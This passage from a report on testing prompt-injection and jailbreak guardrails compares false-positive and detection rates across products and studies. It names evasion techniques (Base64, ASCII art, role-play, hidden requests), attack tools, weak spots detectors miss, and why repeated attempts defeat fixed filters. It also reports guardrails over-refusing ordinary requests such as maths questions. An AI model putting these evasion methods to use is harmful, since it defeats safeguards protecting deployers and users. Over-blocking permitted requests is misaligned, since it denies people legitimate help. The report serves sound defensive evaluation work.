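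Li and Liu do not state which version of Lakera Guard they tested or at what threshold. Their paper first appeared in October 2024, about a year before Lakera introduced tuning for individual applications. The threshold may matter more than the version. Check Point's *Policies*, in the current documentation for Lakera's product, describes four sensitivity levels. L1 produces "very few false positives, if any", while L4, called "Paranoid", produces more false positives and misses very few attacks. L4 is the default. If the default was as strict in 2024 and Li and Liu kept it, they measured the product at the setting with the most false alarms.

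It is also unclear where the 0.16% comes from. Lakera attributes rates "as low as 0.1-0.2%" to tuning its detectors on each customer's data. The 0.16% falls within that range, but Lakera does not specify on the product page whether it comes from a tuned detector. Goehausen and Sousa trace the range to an internal Lakera benchmark, but in its announcement Lakera uses that benchmark to support a different claim, that its new content-moderation model produces 60% fewer false positives.

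Li and Liu's results suggest that Lakera's advertised false-positive rate of 0.16% does not come from PINT either. They measured an overall PINT score of 97.78% for Lakera Guard, almost exactly the 97.7% that Lakera advertises. This score is the average of the detection rate and the share of harmless inputs that passed. But the false-positive rate in their test was 0.8%, five times the advertised rate. Lakera may have measured its two advertised figures on different data or with different settings.

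Other tests have produced still other rates:

| Harmless inputs | False-positive rate | Who measured it |
|---|---|---|
| Not named | 0.16% | Lakera |
| deepset | 0.7% | Palit and Woods |
| PINT | 0.8% | Li and Liu |
| NotInject | 12.4% | Li and Liu |
| WildGuard | 17.4% | Li and Liu |
| ilion-bench | 29.5% | The developer of a competing system |

All of these can be accurate, because a detector's false-positive rate depends on its threshold and on the kind of harmless text it is tested on. Suppose 0.5% of a company's harmless messages resemble NotInject sentences, and the detector flags 12.4% of those and 0.1% of everything else. Its overall false-positive rate is 0.005 × 12.4% + 0.995 × 0.1%, or 0.16%. At a software help desk where 20% of harmless messages resemble NotInject sentences, the same detector at the same threshold would have a rate of 2.6%.

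The WildGuard result may also reflect different definitions of "harmless". WildGuard is a content moderation dataset, so "harmless" there probably means the request itself would do no harm. If some of its harmless prompts use the role-play or commands typical of jailbreaks, a manipulation detector that flags them would be correct by its own definition, but the users who wrote them would still get a refusal.

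NotInject and WildGuard are harder than the average company's traffic, so a deployer should not expect Lakera Guard to block one customer in eight, but should not expect a false-positive rate of 0.16% from an untuned product either. Check Point warns customers to configure their policies to avoid a high false-positive rate, because an application that doesn't identify its project gets every standard detector at L4. One of those detectors flags links to any site outside the million most popular domains, which would include many companies' own websites unless they add them to a list of safe domains.

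### How false alarms add up over a task

An agent's task can fail if any one of its checks raises a false alarm, just as one flagged piece can get a long document blocked. If each check wrongly flags harmless text with probability f and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in n checks is

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

Check Point recommends screening both what an agent sends to a tool and what the tool returns, so 25 tool calls require 50 checks. The table gives the share of harmless tasks with at least one false alarm.

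| False-positive rate per check | 10 checks | 50 checks | 100 checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 0.5% | 2.5% | 4.9% |
| 0.16% | 1.6% | 7.7% | 14.8% |
| 1% | 9.6% | 39.5% | 63.4% |

A detector with a false-positive rate of 1% per check, a rate many researchers use to compare detectors, would interrupt about two in five tasks with 50 checks each. To interrupt no more than 1% of those tasks, it would need a rate of 0.02% per check.

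*Passing the Test You Trained On* reports measurements that can test the formula. The second version of ProtectAI's detector flagged 30.1% of AgentDojo's harmless tool outputs, and the 97 tasks had 339 outputs, or about 3.5 each. The formula predicts at least one false alarm in 1 − 0.699³·⁵, or 71%, of the tasks, and the measured share was 69.1%.

The agreement is not always this close. Meta's first Prompt Guard flagged 31.9% of the same outputs. At that rate, the formula predicts that false alarms would affect 74% of tasks, but they affected only 53.6%. Errors are often not independent, because a detector that wrongly flags one kind of record will flag it repeatedly within the same task. Tasks also differ in length, and several false alarms in one long task still stop only that task. The formula is therefore a reasonable first estimate, but it tends to overestimate the share of tasks stopped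 when false alarms cluster. Deployers who can replay their agent's normal tasks should count the stopped tasks directly.

### How many harmless inputs a test needs

Confirming a lower advertised false-positive rate takes more harmless inputs. If a detector's true false-positive rate is f, the probability of no false alarms in n harmless inputs is (1 − f)ⁿ. Statisticians usually rule out a rate if it would produce the observed result less than 5% of the time. Solving (1 − f)ⁿ = 0.05 gives n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − f), which is close to 3/f when f is small. By this approximation, called the rule of three, a tester who sees no false alarms in n harmless inputs can be 95% confident that the true rate is below 3/n.

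| Claimed limit on the false-positive rate | Harmless inputs needed, with no false alarm |
|---|---|
| 1% | 300 |
| 0.5% | 600 |
| 0.16% | About 1,900 |
| 0.05% | 6,000 |

Even a perfect result on NotInject's 339 sentences can't rule out a rate of 0.8% on similar text.

Lakera's *Baselining Performance Metrics*, a guide for customers testing Lakera Guard before deployment, gives an example with three false alarms in 950 harmless prompts. That is a false-positive rate of 0.32%, but the true rate could be from about 0.07% to 0.9%. A test of this size could not confirm the advertised 0.16% or convincingly disprove it. If the true rate were 0.16%, about a fifth of such tests would still produce three or more false alarms.

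Supporting the 0.16% claim takes at least 1,900 inputs, and a test of that size allows no false alarms. Even a good detector with a true rate of 0.08%, half the claimed limit, would have a 78% chance of raising at least one. The tester would then need more data, about 3,000 inputs in total after one false alarm or 4,800 after three. With 10,000 inputs, a detector could raise eight false alarms and the test would still show that its rate was below 0.16%.

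These numbers are valid only if the inputs are independent, correctly labelled and similar to the deployer's traffic. Two thousand variations on twenty template questions provide much less evidence than two thousand separate questions from customers.

### Trial runs and live traffic

A deployer can collect enough representative inputs by running the guardrail in log-only mode, which records its verdicts without blocking anything. Check Point recommends starting this way and estimates that around 6,000 representative data points are enough to calibrate the product. The deployer then blocks only high-confidence detections at first and gradually extends the blocking. At a false-positive rate of 0.16%, 6,000 harmless requests would produce about ten false alarms. Kong's *AI Lakera Guard Policy*, documentation for a gateway that can pass traffic through Lakera's product, similarly recommends running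 new rules without blocking and checking the logs for false positives before enforcing them.

Running a guardrail in log-only mode puts an upper limit on its false-positive rate before anyone labels any messages. If the guardrail flags 30 of 6,000 requests and nearly all the requests are harmless, the false-positive rate can't be much above 0.5%, even if every flag is wrong. A reviewer can then read the 30 flagged texts to find the actual rate. The detection rate is much harder to measure this way, because any missed attacks are among the 5,970 unflagged texts, which reviewers have no reason to read.

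A deployer can change the threshold without running a new trial. Check Point offers a simulator that uses up to 30 days of past traffic to show how often each of the four sensitivity levels would have flagged something. It covers only the detectors that were switched on during that period, and it counts flags without separating attacks from false alarms. A reviewer needs the flagged text to tell them apart. Kong's gateway can record that text, but the deployer then has to store and protect what its users wrote. Attacks get through during a log-only trial, so Check Point allows for immediate blocking in high-security applications, whose users must accept more false alarms while the deployer adjusts the settings.

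Anthropic's constitutional classifiers screen conversations with its Claude models for dangerous content, such as help with chemical weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports a test on 5,000 conversations chosen at random from live traffic on the free and paid versions of Claude.ai. The classifiers raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations, and added 23.7% to the cost of running the model.

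*Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) reports a much longer test of a newer system. From 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026, Anthropic ran it on live Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic in a "shadow deployment", which logged the system's decisions without acting on them. An inexpensive first detector checked all traffic and sent about 5.5% of it to a more capable second detector. The whole system would have refused 0.05% of queries, so the second detector cleared roughly 99% of the queries the first had flagged. The system added 3.5% to computing costs. The first detector can raise many false alarms with little effect on users, because they see only the second detector's verdict.

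Both refusal figures include any real attacks in the traffic, so the false alarm rates can't have been higher than these figures. This makes them stronger evidence than a rate measured on harmless texts the vendor chose. But the drop from 0.38% to 0.05% may exaggerate the improvement, because the first figure comes from a sample of whole conversations and the second counts single queries. At 0.05% per query, a conversation with eight queries has a 0.4% chance of at least one refusal if refusals are independent. The classifiers also detect a narrow range of content that few people ask about, so a detector of prompt injection in email or web pages may not match these rates.

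A low average refusal rate can also hide a high rate for a small group. If 0.5% of queries were about biology and all the refusals fell on them, an overall rate of 0.05% would mean that one in ten biology queries was refused. Anthropic has had a similar problem with a newer model, Claude Fable 5. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that the company cut the model's biology blocks by about 85% in August 2026 to reduce false positives. It kept the restrictions on work with both peaceful and harmful uses, including virology and toxicology, so legitimate researchers in those fields still face refusals.

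## Independent tests of commercial products

Anthropic could test its classifiers on its own customers' conversations. Outside testers have no such data and often cannot access the product. They write or borrow their prompts, and many use the vendor's settings. Their results are less realistic than measurements on live traffic, but testers with no product to sell have less reason to favor a particular ranking.

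### The Edinburgh test of 2024

Palit and Woods, at the University of Edinburgh, carried out one of the first outside comparisons. In August 2024 they searched the web, code repositories, forums and security-conference guides for tools that filter a model's inputs and outputs, excluding standalone detectors such as Meta's Prompt Guard. Their list had 13 products, nine closed and four open source. They asked the vendors of the closed products for trial or limited access. Four vendors offered free trials, and the others did not respond.

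The published results cover seven products: the four open-source tools, Lakera Guard, Microsoft's Prompt Shields and CalypsoAI's Moderator. They do not cover Arthur, Aim Security, Robust Intelligence, Lasso or Prompt Security. Vendors with weak products may be less willing to allow independent testing, which would make the tested products better than the market as a whole, but the study cannot show whether this is the case.

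The test set had 500 prompts for four sample applications: a French translator, a personal-finance assistant, a tool that turns questions into database queries, and a general chatbot. Attacks made up 75.8% of the prompts. Palit and Woods wrote some by hand and generated the rest with three attack tools. Houyi reads an application's system prompt and builds an injection to fit it. Garak tries known attacks such as "Do Anything Now", and PromptMap adds tricks such as deliberate misspellings and instructions to open an outside web page. Of the 121 harmless prompts, 30 used attack techniques.

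Every product received the prompts twice, first alone and then with the application's system prompt in front. A third test used the public deepset dataset. Each cell below gives the detection rate, then the false-positive rate.

| Product | Prompt alone | With system prompt | deepset data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lakera Guard | 50.1% / 5.7% | 70.9% / 14.0% | 70.7% / 0.7% |
| Microsoft Prompt Shields | 36.4% / 6.6% | 48.0% / 7.4% | 38.9% / 0.0% |
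| CalypsoAI Moderator | 30.0% / 8.2% | 31.9% / 9.9% | 44.4% / 7.2% |
| LLM Guard | 60.4% / 12.3% | 56.2% / 36.3% | 41.4% / 1.0% |
| Vigil | 51.6% / 9.0% | 41.6% / 4.1% | 45.2% / 1.2% |
| Rebuff | 84.0% / 68.0% | Timed out | 75.6% / 28.8% |
| LangKit, similarity scanner | 21.8% / 9.9% | 45.3% / 14.8% | 53.6% / 18.7% |
| LangKit, canary scanner | 13.0% / 0.0% | 13.9% / 0.0% | 2.2% / 0.2% |
| GPT-3.5 as a judge | 93.9% / 43.8% | 98.9% / 85.9% | 95.0% / 43.1% |

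Lakera Guard caught half the attacks when given only the prompt, and the other two closed products caught about a third. Li and Liu measured a score of 96.4% for Lakera Guard on Lakera's own PINT benchmark, in a paper that appeared two months after the Edinburgh search.

The false-positive rates of the three closed products are too close to rank. On 121 harmless prompts, Lakera raised seven false alarms, Microsoft eight and CalypsoAI ten, and seven in 121 is compatible with a true rate from about 3% to 12%. The detection rates are based on 379 attacks, so Lakera's lead in detection is unlikely to be due to chance.

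With the system prompt added, Lakera caught about 80 more attacks, but its false alarms rose from 7 to 17. LLM Guard did worse on both counts. Some products may have reacted to the system prompt itself, since a developer's instructions can look like an attack. A vendor could object that an application should mark which text comes from the user, as AWS tells its customers to do, and that a test combining the user's text with the system prompt measures a badly configured product.

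Results also varied with the tool that generated the attack. Without system prompts, Lakera missed 22% of the Houyi attacks and CalypsoAI missed 95%. In both rounds, all three closed products missed between 83% and 100% of the PromptMap attacks. Palit and Woods warn that these groups are small, and the breakdown implies overall detection rates up to six percentage points higher than the main results, so only the large differences are informative.

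In Palit and Woods's test on their own prompts, GPT-3.5, a general-purpose model included as a baseline, had the highest accuracy, at 84.8%, compared with 60.8% for Lakera Guard. It scored this high by flagging nearly every prompt. Because 75.8% of the prompts were attacks, a filter that flagged every prompt would have been 75.8% accurate, higher than any product in the table. Palit and Woods rightly conclude that a judge with a false-positive rate above 40% is unusable whatever its accuracy. Rebuff also had too many false positives, and it took 29 seconds per prompt, compared with 0.07 seconds for Lakera Guard.

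Every product was more accurate on the deepset data, and Palit and Woods suggest that its attacks are simpler or that vendors had trained on them. Either could explain Lakera's gain, because its detection rate rose by 20 points and its false positives almost disappeared. Microsoft's accuracy rose from 50.2% to 77.3%, but its detection rate rose only from 36.4% to 38.9%. Much of its accuracy gain came from the larger share of harmless prompts in the deepset data, about 60%. At Microsoft's earlier error rates, that larger share alone would have raised its accuracy to about 71%.

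These rates are out of date. Lakera and CalypsoAI have new owners, although Red Hat's *Secure Model Inference with F5 AI Guardrails* still describes F5's product as "powered by Calypso AI". LLM Guard no longer has maintainers. Deployers can use the Edinburgh study to see how much results depend on the test, but should not use it to rank current versions.

### BELLS-O and the default settings of Lakera Guard

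*BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026) is the broadest recent comparison of guardrails by people who do not sell them. It tests 33 systems from 17 developers, including specialised detectors and general-purpose models prompted to act as judges. The researchers worked with the Centre pour la Sécurité de l'IA, an AI safety organisation in Paris, on a grant from the UK AI Security Institute.

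For their own jailbreak data, they took 620 harmful requests and 100 harmless ones and disguised each in nine ways. Some disguises were mechanical, such as Base64 encoding, swapping letters for digits, or drawing the words as ASCII art (pictures made of keyboard characters). Others used a role-play scenario, a translation into a language that models handle poorly, or a list of innocent questions with the request hidden inside. This produced 6,406 prompts, to which they added three outside collections. A harmless request in a jailbreak disguise still counted as harmless. These are the averages over the four jailbreak datasets:

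| System | Jailbreaks caught | Harmless requests flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Lakera Guard, default policy | 95.3% | 81.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 90.5% | 15.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.4% | 12.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 77.7% | 14.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 76.6% | 25.6% |
| Ministral 3B | 74.4% | 29.3% |
| Ministral 14B | 68.3% | 9.7% |

Much of Lakera Guard's 81.9% false-positive rate comes from a disagreement about what to flag. Lakera Guard checks for manipulation, while Waibl and colleagues wanted to know whether the underlying request was harmful. The other dedicated jailbreak detectors had the same problem, each with a false-positive rate above 25%. In addition, all the harmless prompts in one of the outside collections come from wrapping a single sentence in hundreds of ways, so a detector that flags the wrappers repeats the same mistake. Few customers encode their questions in Base64, but role-play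 is more common, so the result matters more for a storytelling app than for a bank's help page.

On two public prompt-injection datasets, deepset and Malignant, Lakera Guard caught 95.6% of injections and flagged 14.4% of harmless prompts. If one request in 1,000 were an attack and the rest resembled those harmless prompts, Lakera's customers would get about 150 false alarms for each attack caught. PIGuard, the open detector that did badly on simulated agents, caught 92.1% of injections here with 0.3% false positives, though it may have benefited from training on these public datasets. No general-purpose model caught more than 69.2%, but Waibl and colleagues had told those models to look for harmful content. They acknowledge that instructions about injection might narrow the gap.

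On the deepset data alone, Palit and Woods had measured 70.7% detection and 0.7% false positives for Lakera Guard. Both rates were higher in the later study by Waibl and colleagues. A more sensitive threshold could explain the increase, though the second dataset could also account for some of it. If Waibl and colleagues' "default policy" ran at L4, Check Point's current default and most sensitive level, their figures show what a new customer gets before changing any settings, and a customer who chose L1 would see far fewer false alarms but more missed attacks.

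Of the 13 attack techniques, ASCII art had the lowest median detection rate, at 11.6%, and 17 of the 19 systems caught less than half of these attacks. The other two also flagged most harmless ASCII art, so they were probably detecting the format rather than the attack.

Waibl and colleagues also found a bias in their own data. They had used a version of a Mistral model to write some of the harmful prompts, and a small Mistral judge scored highest in the first run, with about 97%. They suspected that the judge recognised the related model's style. After a model from outside the test paraphrased the prompts, the judge's score fell to 94%, while the other systems' scores changed little. A vendor could unknowingly give its product the same advantage by writing test prompts with the model it used to generate training data.

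The best specialised and general-purpose systems all caught 93% to 96% of undisguised harmful content. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard did best on user inputs, catching 94.9% with no false alarms. But Waibl and colleagues left borderline cases out of this part of the test, and zero false alarms on 300 harmless prompts rules out only a false-alarm rate above 1%. Qwen3Guard had caught only about a third of Young's new harmful prompts, many of them disguised as ordinary business. Deployers therefore need to know which kind of request their users are likely to send.

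### Filters on the large cloud platforms

Much of the recent evidence on Microsoft's, Amazon's and Google's prompt-attack filters comes from rivals such as NeuralTrust and GuardionAI. *How Good Are the LLM Guardrails on the Market?* also comes from an interested party, Unit 42, the threat-research team of Palo Alto Networks, which sells AI security products and lists them in the article. Unit 42 tested three major cloud platforms before 10 March 2025 and says it withheld their names to stay impartial. Withholding the names protects the platforms from an unfair comparison, but it also means customers cannot use the results to choose between them.

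Unit 42 enabled every safety filter at its strictest setting and used the same underlying language model on all three platforms. The 1,000 harmless prompts covered general knowledge, mathematics, photography and Python code, and some used words such as "kill" innocently. The 123 attacks came from JailbreakBench, a public collection, and human reviewers had already judged each one successful against a model.

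| Platform | Attacks blocked by the input filter | Harmless prompts blocked by the input filter | Attacks blocked by the output filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platform 1 | 65 (53%) | 1 (0.1%) | 2 |
| Platform 2 | 112 (91%) | 6 (0.6%) | 1 |
| Platform 3 | 114 (92%) | 131 (13.1%) | 0 |

Platform 3 caught two more attacks than Platform 2 but raised 125 more false alarms. If one request in 1,000 were an attack, about 13% of Platform 2's input blocks would be correct, compared with 0.7% of Platform 3's. Of Platform 3's 131 false alarms, 95 were mathematics questions and 25 were requests to review harmless code. A tutoring company would quickly notice the blocked mathematics questions. A milder setting might fix the problem, but Unit 42 did not test any.

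The output filters may work better than their tiny numbers suggest, because the model itself refused many of the attacks that got past the input filter, which left the output filters nothing to block. *SoK* (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a survey of jailbreak guardrails, uses two measures to avoid this confusion. The pass-guardrail rate is the share of attacks that the guardrail lets through, so it describes the product alone. The attack success rate is the share of all attacks that get past the guardrail and also produce a harmful answer, so it depends on the model too. If a guardrail passes 9% of attacks and the model refuses nine in ten of those, the attack success rate is 0.9%.

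Wang and colleagues also argue that earlier evaluations overlooked false positives and computational overhead. They propose measuring every guardrail on its security, its effect on harmless queries, and the delay and GPU memory it adds. A cloud customer can measure the delay but cannot see how much memory a hosted filter uses.

Academic tests of hosted content filters mostly cover older or different services. *Lost in Moderation* (2025) audited how five services handle hate speech against particular groups: OpenAI's moderation service, Perspective from Google's sister company Jigsaw, Azure Content Moderator, Google's Natural Language API and Amazon Comprehend. According to its subtitle, they both over- and under-moderate such speech. The audit did not cover Prompt Shields, Model Armor or Bedrock Guardrails, which Microsoft, Google and Amazon now sell for language-model applications, so it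 offers little evidence of how those filters perform. In *GuardrailAgent* (2026), OpenAI's service flagged 2.2% of harmless prompts, against 0.1% for Meta's Llama Guard 4 and 1.6% for the paper's own method. The researchers promoting that method had also revised the set of harmless prompts.

OpenAI's moderation service was also the only closed product in Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency*. Artificial Analysis, which tests AI models commercially, ran the comparison in partnership with NVIDIA and included several of NVIDIA's safety classifiers. The company says it worked independently, and it published every prompt and policy it gave the models so others can check the set-up for bias. It used 7,232 prompts from three public datasets and notes that guardrail models still have no common evaluation standard.

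Artificial Analysis's headline score is the average of the F1 scores on the three datasets. This average is hard to interpret because F1 depends on the share of harmful prompts, which varies widely between the datasets. About 7% of prompts are harmful in ToxicChat, which consists of real chatbot requests, and 44% in XSTest, which tests for over-defence. A classifier that caught 90% of harmful prompts and flagged 5% of harmless ones on both would have an F1 of 70% on ToxicChat and 92% on XSTest. Artificial Analysis also charts the share of unsafe prompts caught and the share of safe ones allowed, which are more useful to a deployer than the headline score.

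### Tests of open tools

Outsiders can test open-source guardrails without permission and inspect the code when something goes wrong. *Enhancing Security in LLM Applications* (Gakh and Bahsi, 2025) compares LLM Guard, Vigil and Rebuff on one type of attack, the prompt leak, in which a user tricks an application into revealing its system prompt. Gakh and Bahsi, who work at universities in Estonia and the United States, built a document-reading chatbot, wrote attacks in 11 styles and kept 1,000 of each style that made the chatbot leak its prompt. They added 1,000 harmless prompts.

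Checking that the attacks work addresses one of the most common complaints about guardrail tests, that detectors lose points for ignoring harmless text. Gakh and Bahsi concluded that Vigil was the best choice for minimizing false positives and Rebuff the best for average needs. Palit and Woods had found Rebuff too slow and far too likely to flag harmless prompts. These findings are compatible because Gakh and Bahsi compared the tools at their peak performance on one narrow task, while Palit and Woods tried many kinds of attack.

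Gakh and Bahsi also found a design fault that would not be visible in an overall score. Vigil and Rebuff both plant secret "canary words" in the system prompt. If a canary word appears in the model's answer, the prompt has leaked. This check was ineffective against prompt leaks in both tools, and Gakh and Bahsi proposed repairs. They also found a way to bypass Rebuff's language-model judge. A customer of a closed product would see only the missed attacks and would have to wait for the vendor to find the cause.

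Mozilla.ai's *Can Open-Source Guardrails Really Protect AI Agents?* covered two kinds of open model. The injection detectors were all encoder-only models, which output a score instead of text, so an attacker cannot make them write something else, though crafted text can still fool them. The others, FlowJudge and GLIDER, are small language models that score text against written criteria. Mozilla.ai considered them for judging whether an agent had made the correct tool call. Checking tool calls is closer to what an agent's owner needs than another test on chat prompts. The test also led Mozilla.ai to view PIGuard favourably, but Liu's later study of open detectors did not support that view for agents.

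*Benchmarking AI decision models against traditional guardrails* (Cyril, 2026) compares Jev decision models, which return probabilities, with Red Hat's own guardrails on safety, cost and delay. Red Hat ran the test and had a commercial interest in the result, because it develops and supports NeMo Guardrails, an open-source toolkit, with NVIDIA (Red Hat, *Developing LLM guardrail configs locally with NeMo Guardrails*, 2026). A result in favour of Jev, the newcomer, is therefore more persuasive than one against it.

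*Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (2026), a separate audit of models of this type, used 150 attacks and 150 harmless prompts from Tensor Trust, a public collection. At a 1% false-positive rate, three of the five larger models caught 96% to 99% of the attacks, and the other two caught about 80%. Smaller models were weaker. At the default threshold of 0.5, Tev1-0.8B missed 89% of the attacks and Laya-421M missed 39%. With only 150 harmless prompts, a 1% false-positive rate depends on one or two of them. The larger models' detection rates are also far above the 12.5% that Jev itself achieved at the same false-positive rate in the eBay study by Lan and colleagues, where most attacks were indirect injections. The audit also found a fault in one set-up, which treated cut-off answers as harmless. Because attacks tended to cause cut-off answers, the system's overall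 detection rate fell to 55%.

Some comparisons are less neutral than they look. Waibl and colleagues note that the AI Guardrails Index, which covers 24 systems, comes from a guardrail vendor whose products lead most of the index's categories. Fiddler's *2025 benchmarks report* describes the company's own guardrails as the fastest, most cost-effective and secure, and Amazon's and Microsoft's as "middle of the pack". A vendor can also publicise only the outside tests it wins. IBM Research's *IBM’s safety checkers top a new AI benchmark* promotes IBM's success on GuardBench, which combines 40 safety datasets. The headline accurately reflects the result, but GuardBench predates the current generation of guardrails and does not measure delay or cost.

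### Obstacles to testing closed services

The most basic obstacle to independent testing is getting access to the products. Five of the nine closed vendors on the Edinburgh list did not provide a trial. GuardionAI's leaderboard, *Comprehensive benchmark for prompt injection detection across languages*, lists Lakera Guard, LLM Guard and Prompt Guard 2 without results, although anyone can download the last two. A free account may also allow too few prompts for a thorough test. Two of the four jailbreak datasets in *BELLS-O* together contain more than 15,000 prompts, well above the monthly limit of Lakera's free tier.

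Some software licences forbid customers from publishing benchmark results or set conditions for doing so, so testers have to read each service's terms before releasing figures. The gaps in the Edinburgh study have a different cause. Palit and Woods attribute them to vendors that did not answer, and suggest that a body with the standing to bring vendors together, such as MITRE, could get more cooperation than two academics.

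Hosted products also change without the tester's knowledge. According to the Edinburgh comparison, Lakera updated its product daily in 2024, and most of the other closed vendors did not publish how often they updated theirs. Two testers who use the same prompts a month apart may therefore be testing different detectors. A tester can name the exact version of an open model, but for a hosted product the best substitute is the date of the run, ideally with a repeat some months later. Palit and Woods propose such repeats, partly to find out whether vendors are training on testers' prompts, which would make the second result overstate the product's accuracy.

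Closed products often give testers too little information to make a fair comparison. Many return a decision with no score, so outside testers cannot plot detection against false positives or set two products to the same false-positive rate. Fiddler complains that Amazon and Microsoft offer only low, medium and high thresholds. Testers then have to choose a setting, and their choices differ. Unit 42 chose the strictest, Waibl and colleagues used Lakera's default policy, and Palit and Woods do not report which thresholds they used. Anyone comparing the three studies is therefore comparing these choices as much as the products.

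### The vendors' objections

Vendors give reasons in their own publications to discount poor results in outside tests. Lakera credits its lowest false-positive rates to tuning on each customer's data, and an outside tester's account lacks that tuning. Microsoft says no single accuracy estimate applies to every use. A third objection is that test prompts are unlike real traffic. Faulkner, Akpinar and Dressman (2026), who work at Microsoft, support this objection in *CorrectGuard*, writing that benchmark performance "may provide a poor estimate" of how a guardrail performs in production.

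The point about tuning is fair for false alarms. A product that flags 14% of harmless prompts by default may flag very few after a month of adjustment. But everyone starts with the default settings and some customers never adjust them, so testing those settings still measures performance that customers get. The point is weaker for missed attacks. If a vendor raises the threshold to reduce false alarms, the detector will miss more attacks, and the closed products in the Edinburgh test already missed half or more when they saw the prompts alone. They most often missed attacks from PromptMap, a tool anyone can download.

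The criticism that test prompts are unrealistic applies to some tests more than others. A test set in which three-quarters of the prompts are attacks distorts accuracy and precision but does not affect detection and false-positive rates. Palit and Woods acknowledge that their attacks are modelled on other researchers' work and may not resemble what criminals send. *BELLS-O* includes harmless requests that almost no customer would write. By contrast, Unit 42's mathematics questions are ordinary, and Platform 3 blocked 95 of them.

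Vendors can see real traffic only if their customers allow it. Faulkner and colleagues describe cloud contracts that bar people from reading what users type, and stricter ones that also bar other models from reading it. The operator knows what the guardrail decided but cannot tell whether it was right. They propose using labelled public data to train or prompt a second model to predict whether each verdict is correct, then applying that model to verdicts on private traffic.

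The paper tests whether a second model can predict when a guardrail's verdict is right, using 13 public datasets and holding out one at a time to imitate unfamiliar traffic. It uses three open classifiers in place of closed products, so it has no error rates for Microsoft's own. Averaged over the datasets, IBM's Granite Guardian classified 58% of texts correctly. The best second model, a prompted GPT-5.4, correctly predicted whether Granite's verdict was right in 84% of cases. The other two classifiers were right on 68% and 69% of texts, and the best second models for them predicted correctly in 79% and 83% of cases. An operator who would accept no more than 15% wrong verdicts could keep only 37.5% to 52% of verdicts with the best method. The predictions are useful for finding where a guardrail fails, but too unreliable to replace a labelled test.

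Vendors that think an outside test is unfair can repeat it with the product set up as they recommend and publish both error rates. Waibl and colleagues have released their testing code and offer their four datasets to people who apply for access.

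## Why a fixed test overstates protection against persistent attackers

Most of the tests described so far try each attack on a fixed list once and count how many the guardrail flags. An attacker whose first prompt fails can write another, and only one has to get through, so a 99% detection rate on such a list does not mean that 99 in 100 attackers will fail.

### From one attempt to many

The formula for false alarms over an agent's task also applies to repeated attacks. If each attempt gets through with probability p and the attempts are independent, the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

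1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If a filter misses 1% of attacks, the probability that at least one of 100 attempts gets through is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%.

| Share of attacks missed | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 65.1% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |
| 2% | 18.3% | 86.7% | Over 99.9% |
| 1% | 9.6% | 63.4% | Over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63.2% |

In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) use the formula to explain why tests that allow different numbers of attempts are hard to compare. They warn that the formula may not hold for attackers who adapt or for requests of unequal difficulty, and they recommend that testers report cumulative failure over repeated attempts.

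To get past a guardrail, an attacker usually has to change a blocked prompt, because a small classifier gives the same text the same score every time. A language model used as a judge is less consistent, and so is the protected model. Nguyen and colleagues sent Llama 2, an older Meta model, 50 harmful requests in their original wording. Their language-model judge found no harmful answers when the model answered each request once, but found at least one harmful answer for half of the requests when the model answered each 100 times.

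Repeated attempts also give the judge more chances to make a mistake. If a judge wrongly marks 1% of safe answers as harmful, and its errors are independent, it has a 63% chance of wrongly marking at least one of 100 safe answers. A simpler check, which counted any answer without a refusal phrase as a success, put the success rate over 100 answers at 100%, but some of those answers were incoherent or unrelated to the request.

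### How real attempts compare with the formula

Published figures for language models allow a test of the independence assumption. Anthropic gives several in its system card for Claude Opus 5, a technical report on that model's safety tests. Single attempts against GPT 5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, succeeded 3.1% of the time, and an attacker had a 20.0% chance of succeeding within 15 attempts. If attempts were independent, that chance would be 1 − 0.969¹⁵, or about 38%.

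The attacks were indirect injections that participants in a public competition had written for 28 scenarios. From these, the testers selected 1,130 that worked well across models. Anthropic ran its own models without extra safeguards, but it ran OpenAI's models through the public service, which may include such safeguards. An earlier test of Claude Opus 4.5, reported in The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, used a different set of attacks and allowed up to 100 attempts.

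| Model | One attempt | Number of attempts | Measured success | Success if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 15 | 20.0% | 37.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 15 | 5.5% | 7.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 15 | 2.0% | 3.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 33.6% | 38.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 63% | 99.2% |

The measured rates are all lower than the formula predicts, and for Opus 4.5 the gap grows with the number of attempts. This is probably because some tasks are much easier to attack than others. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) explains the effect for repeated attempts in general. The chance that every attempt fails shrinks exponentially on any single problem, but its average across problems shrinks more slowly because the success rate of a single attempt differs between problems.

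An invented example comes close to the figures for GPT 5.6 Sol. Suppose each attempt has a 14% chance of success in 22% of the tasks and no chance in the rest. The average success rate is then 0.22 × 14%, or 3.1%, for a single attempt and 0.22 × (1 − 0.86¹⁵), or 19.7%, within 15 attempts. It can never exceed 22%. The real tasks surely vary more gradually, but the example shows that an average can hide a much higher risk for some deployers. A deployer whose application resembled one of the weak tasks would face a 90% chance of a breach within 15 attempts.

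Anthropic competes with OpenAI, but OpenAI's own tests gave a similar rate for single attempts. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports that 3.77% of indirect injections succeeded against Sol. The two companies' results for the smaller versions of GPT 5.6 agree much less. OpenAI's tests ranked Sol worst of the three versions and Luna best, at 2.94%, while Luna did worst in Anthropic's tests, with a 43.9% chance of a breach within 15 attempts. The companies used different attacks and different numbers of attempts, and either difference could explain the reversal.

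### Attacks designed for a particular defence

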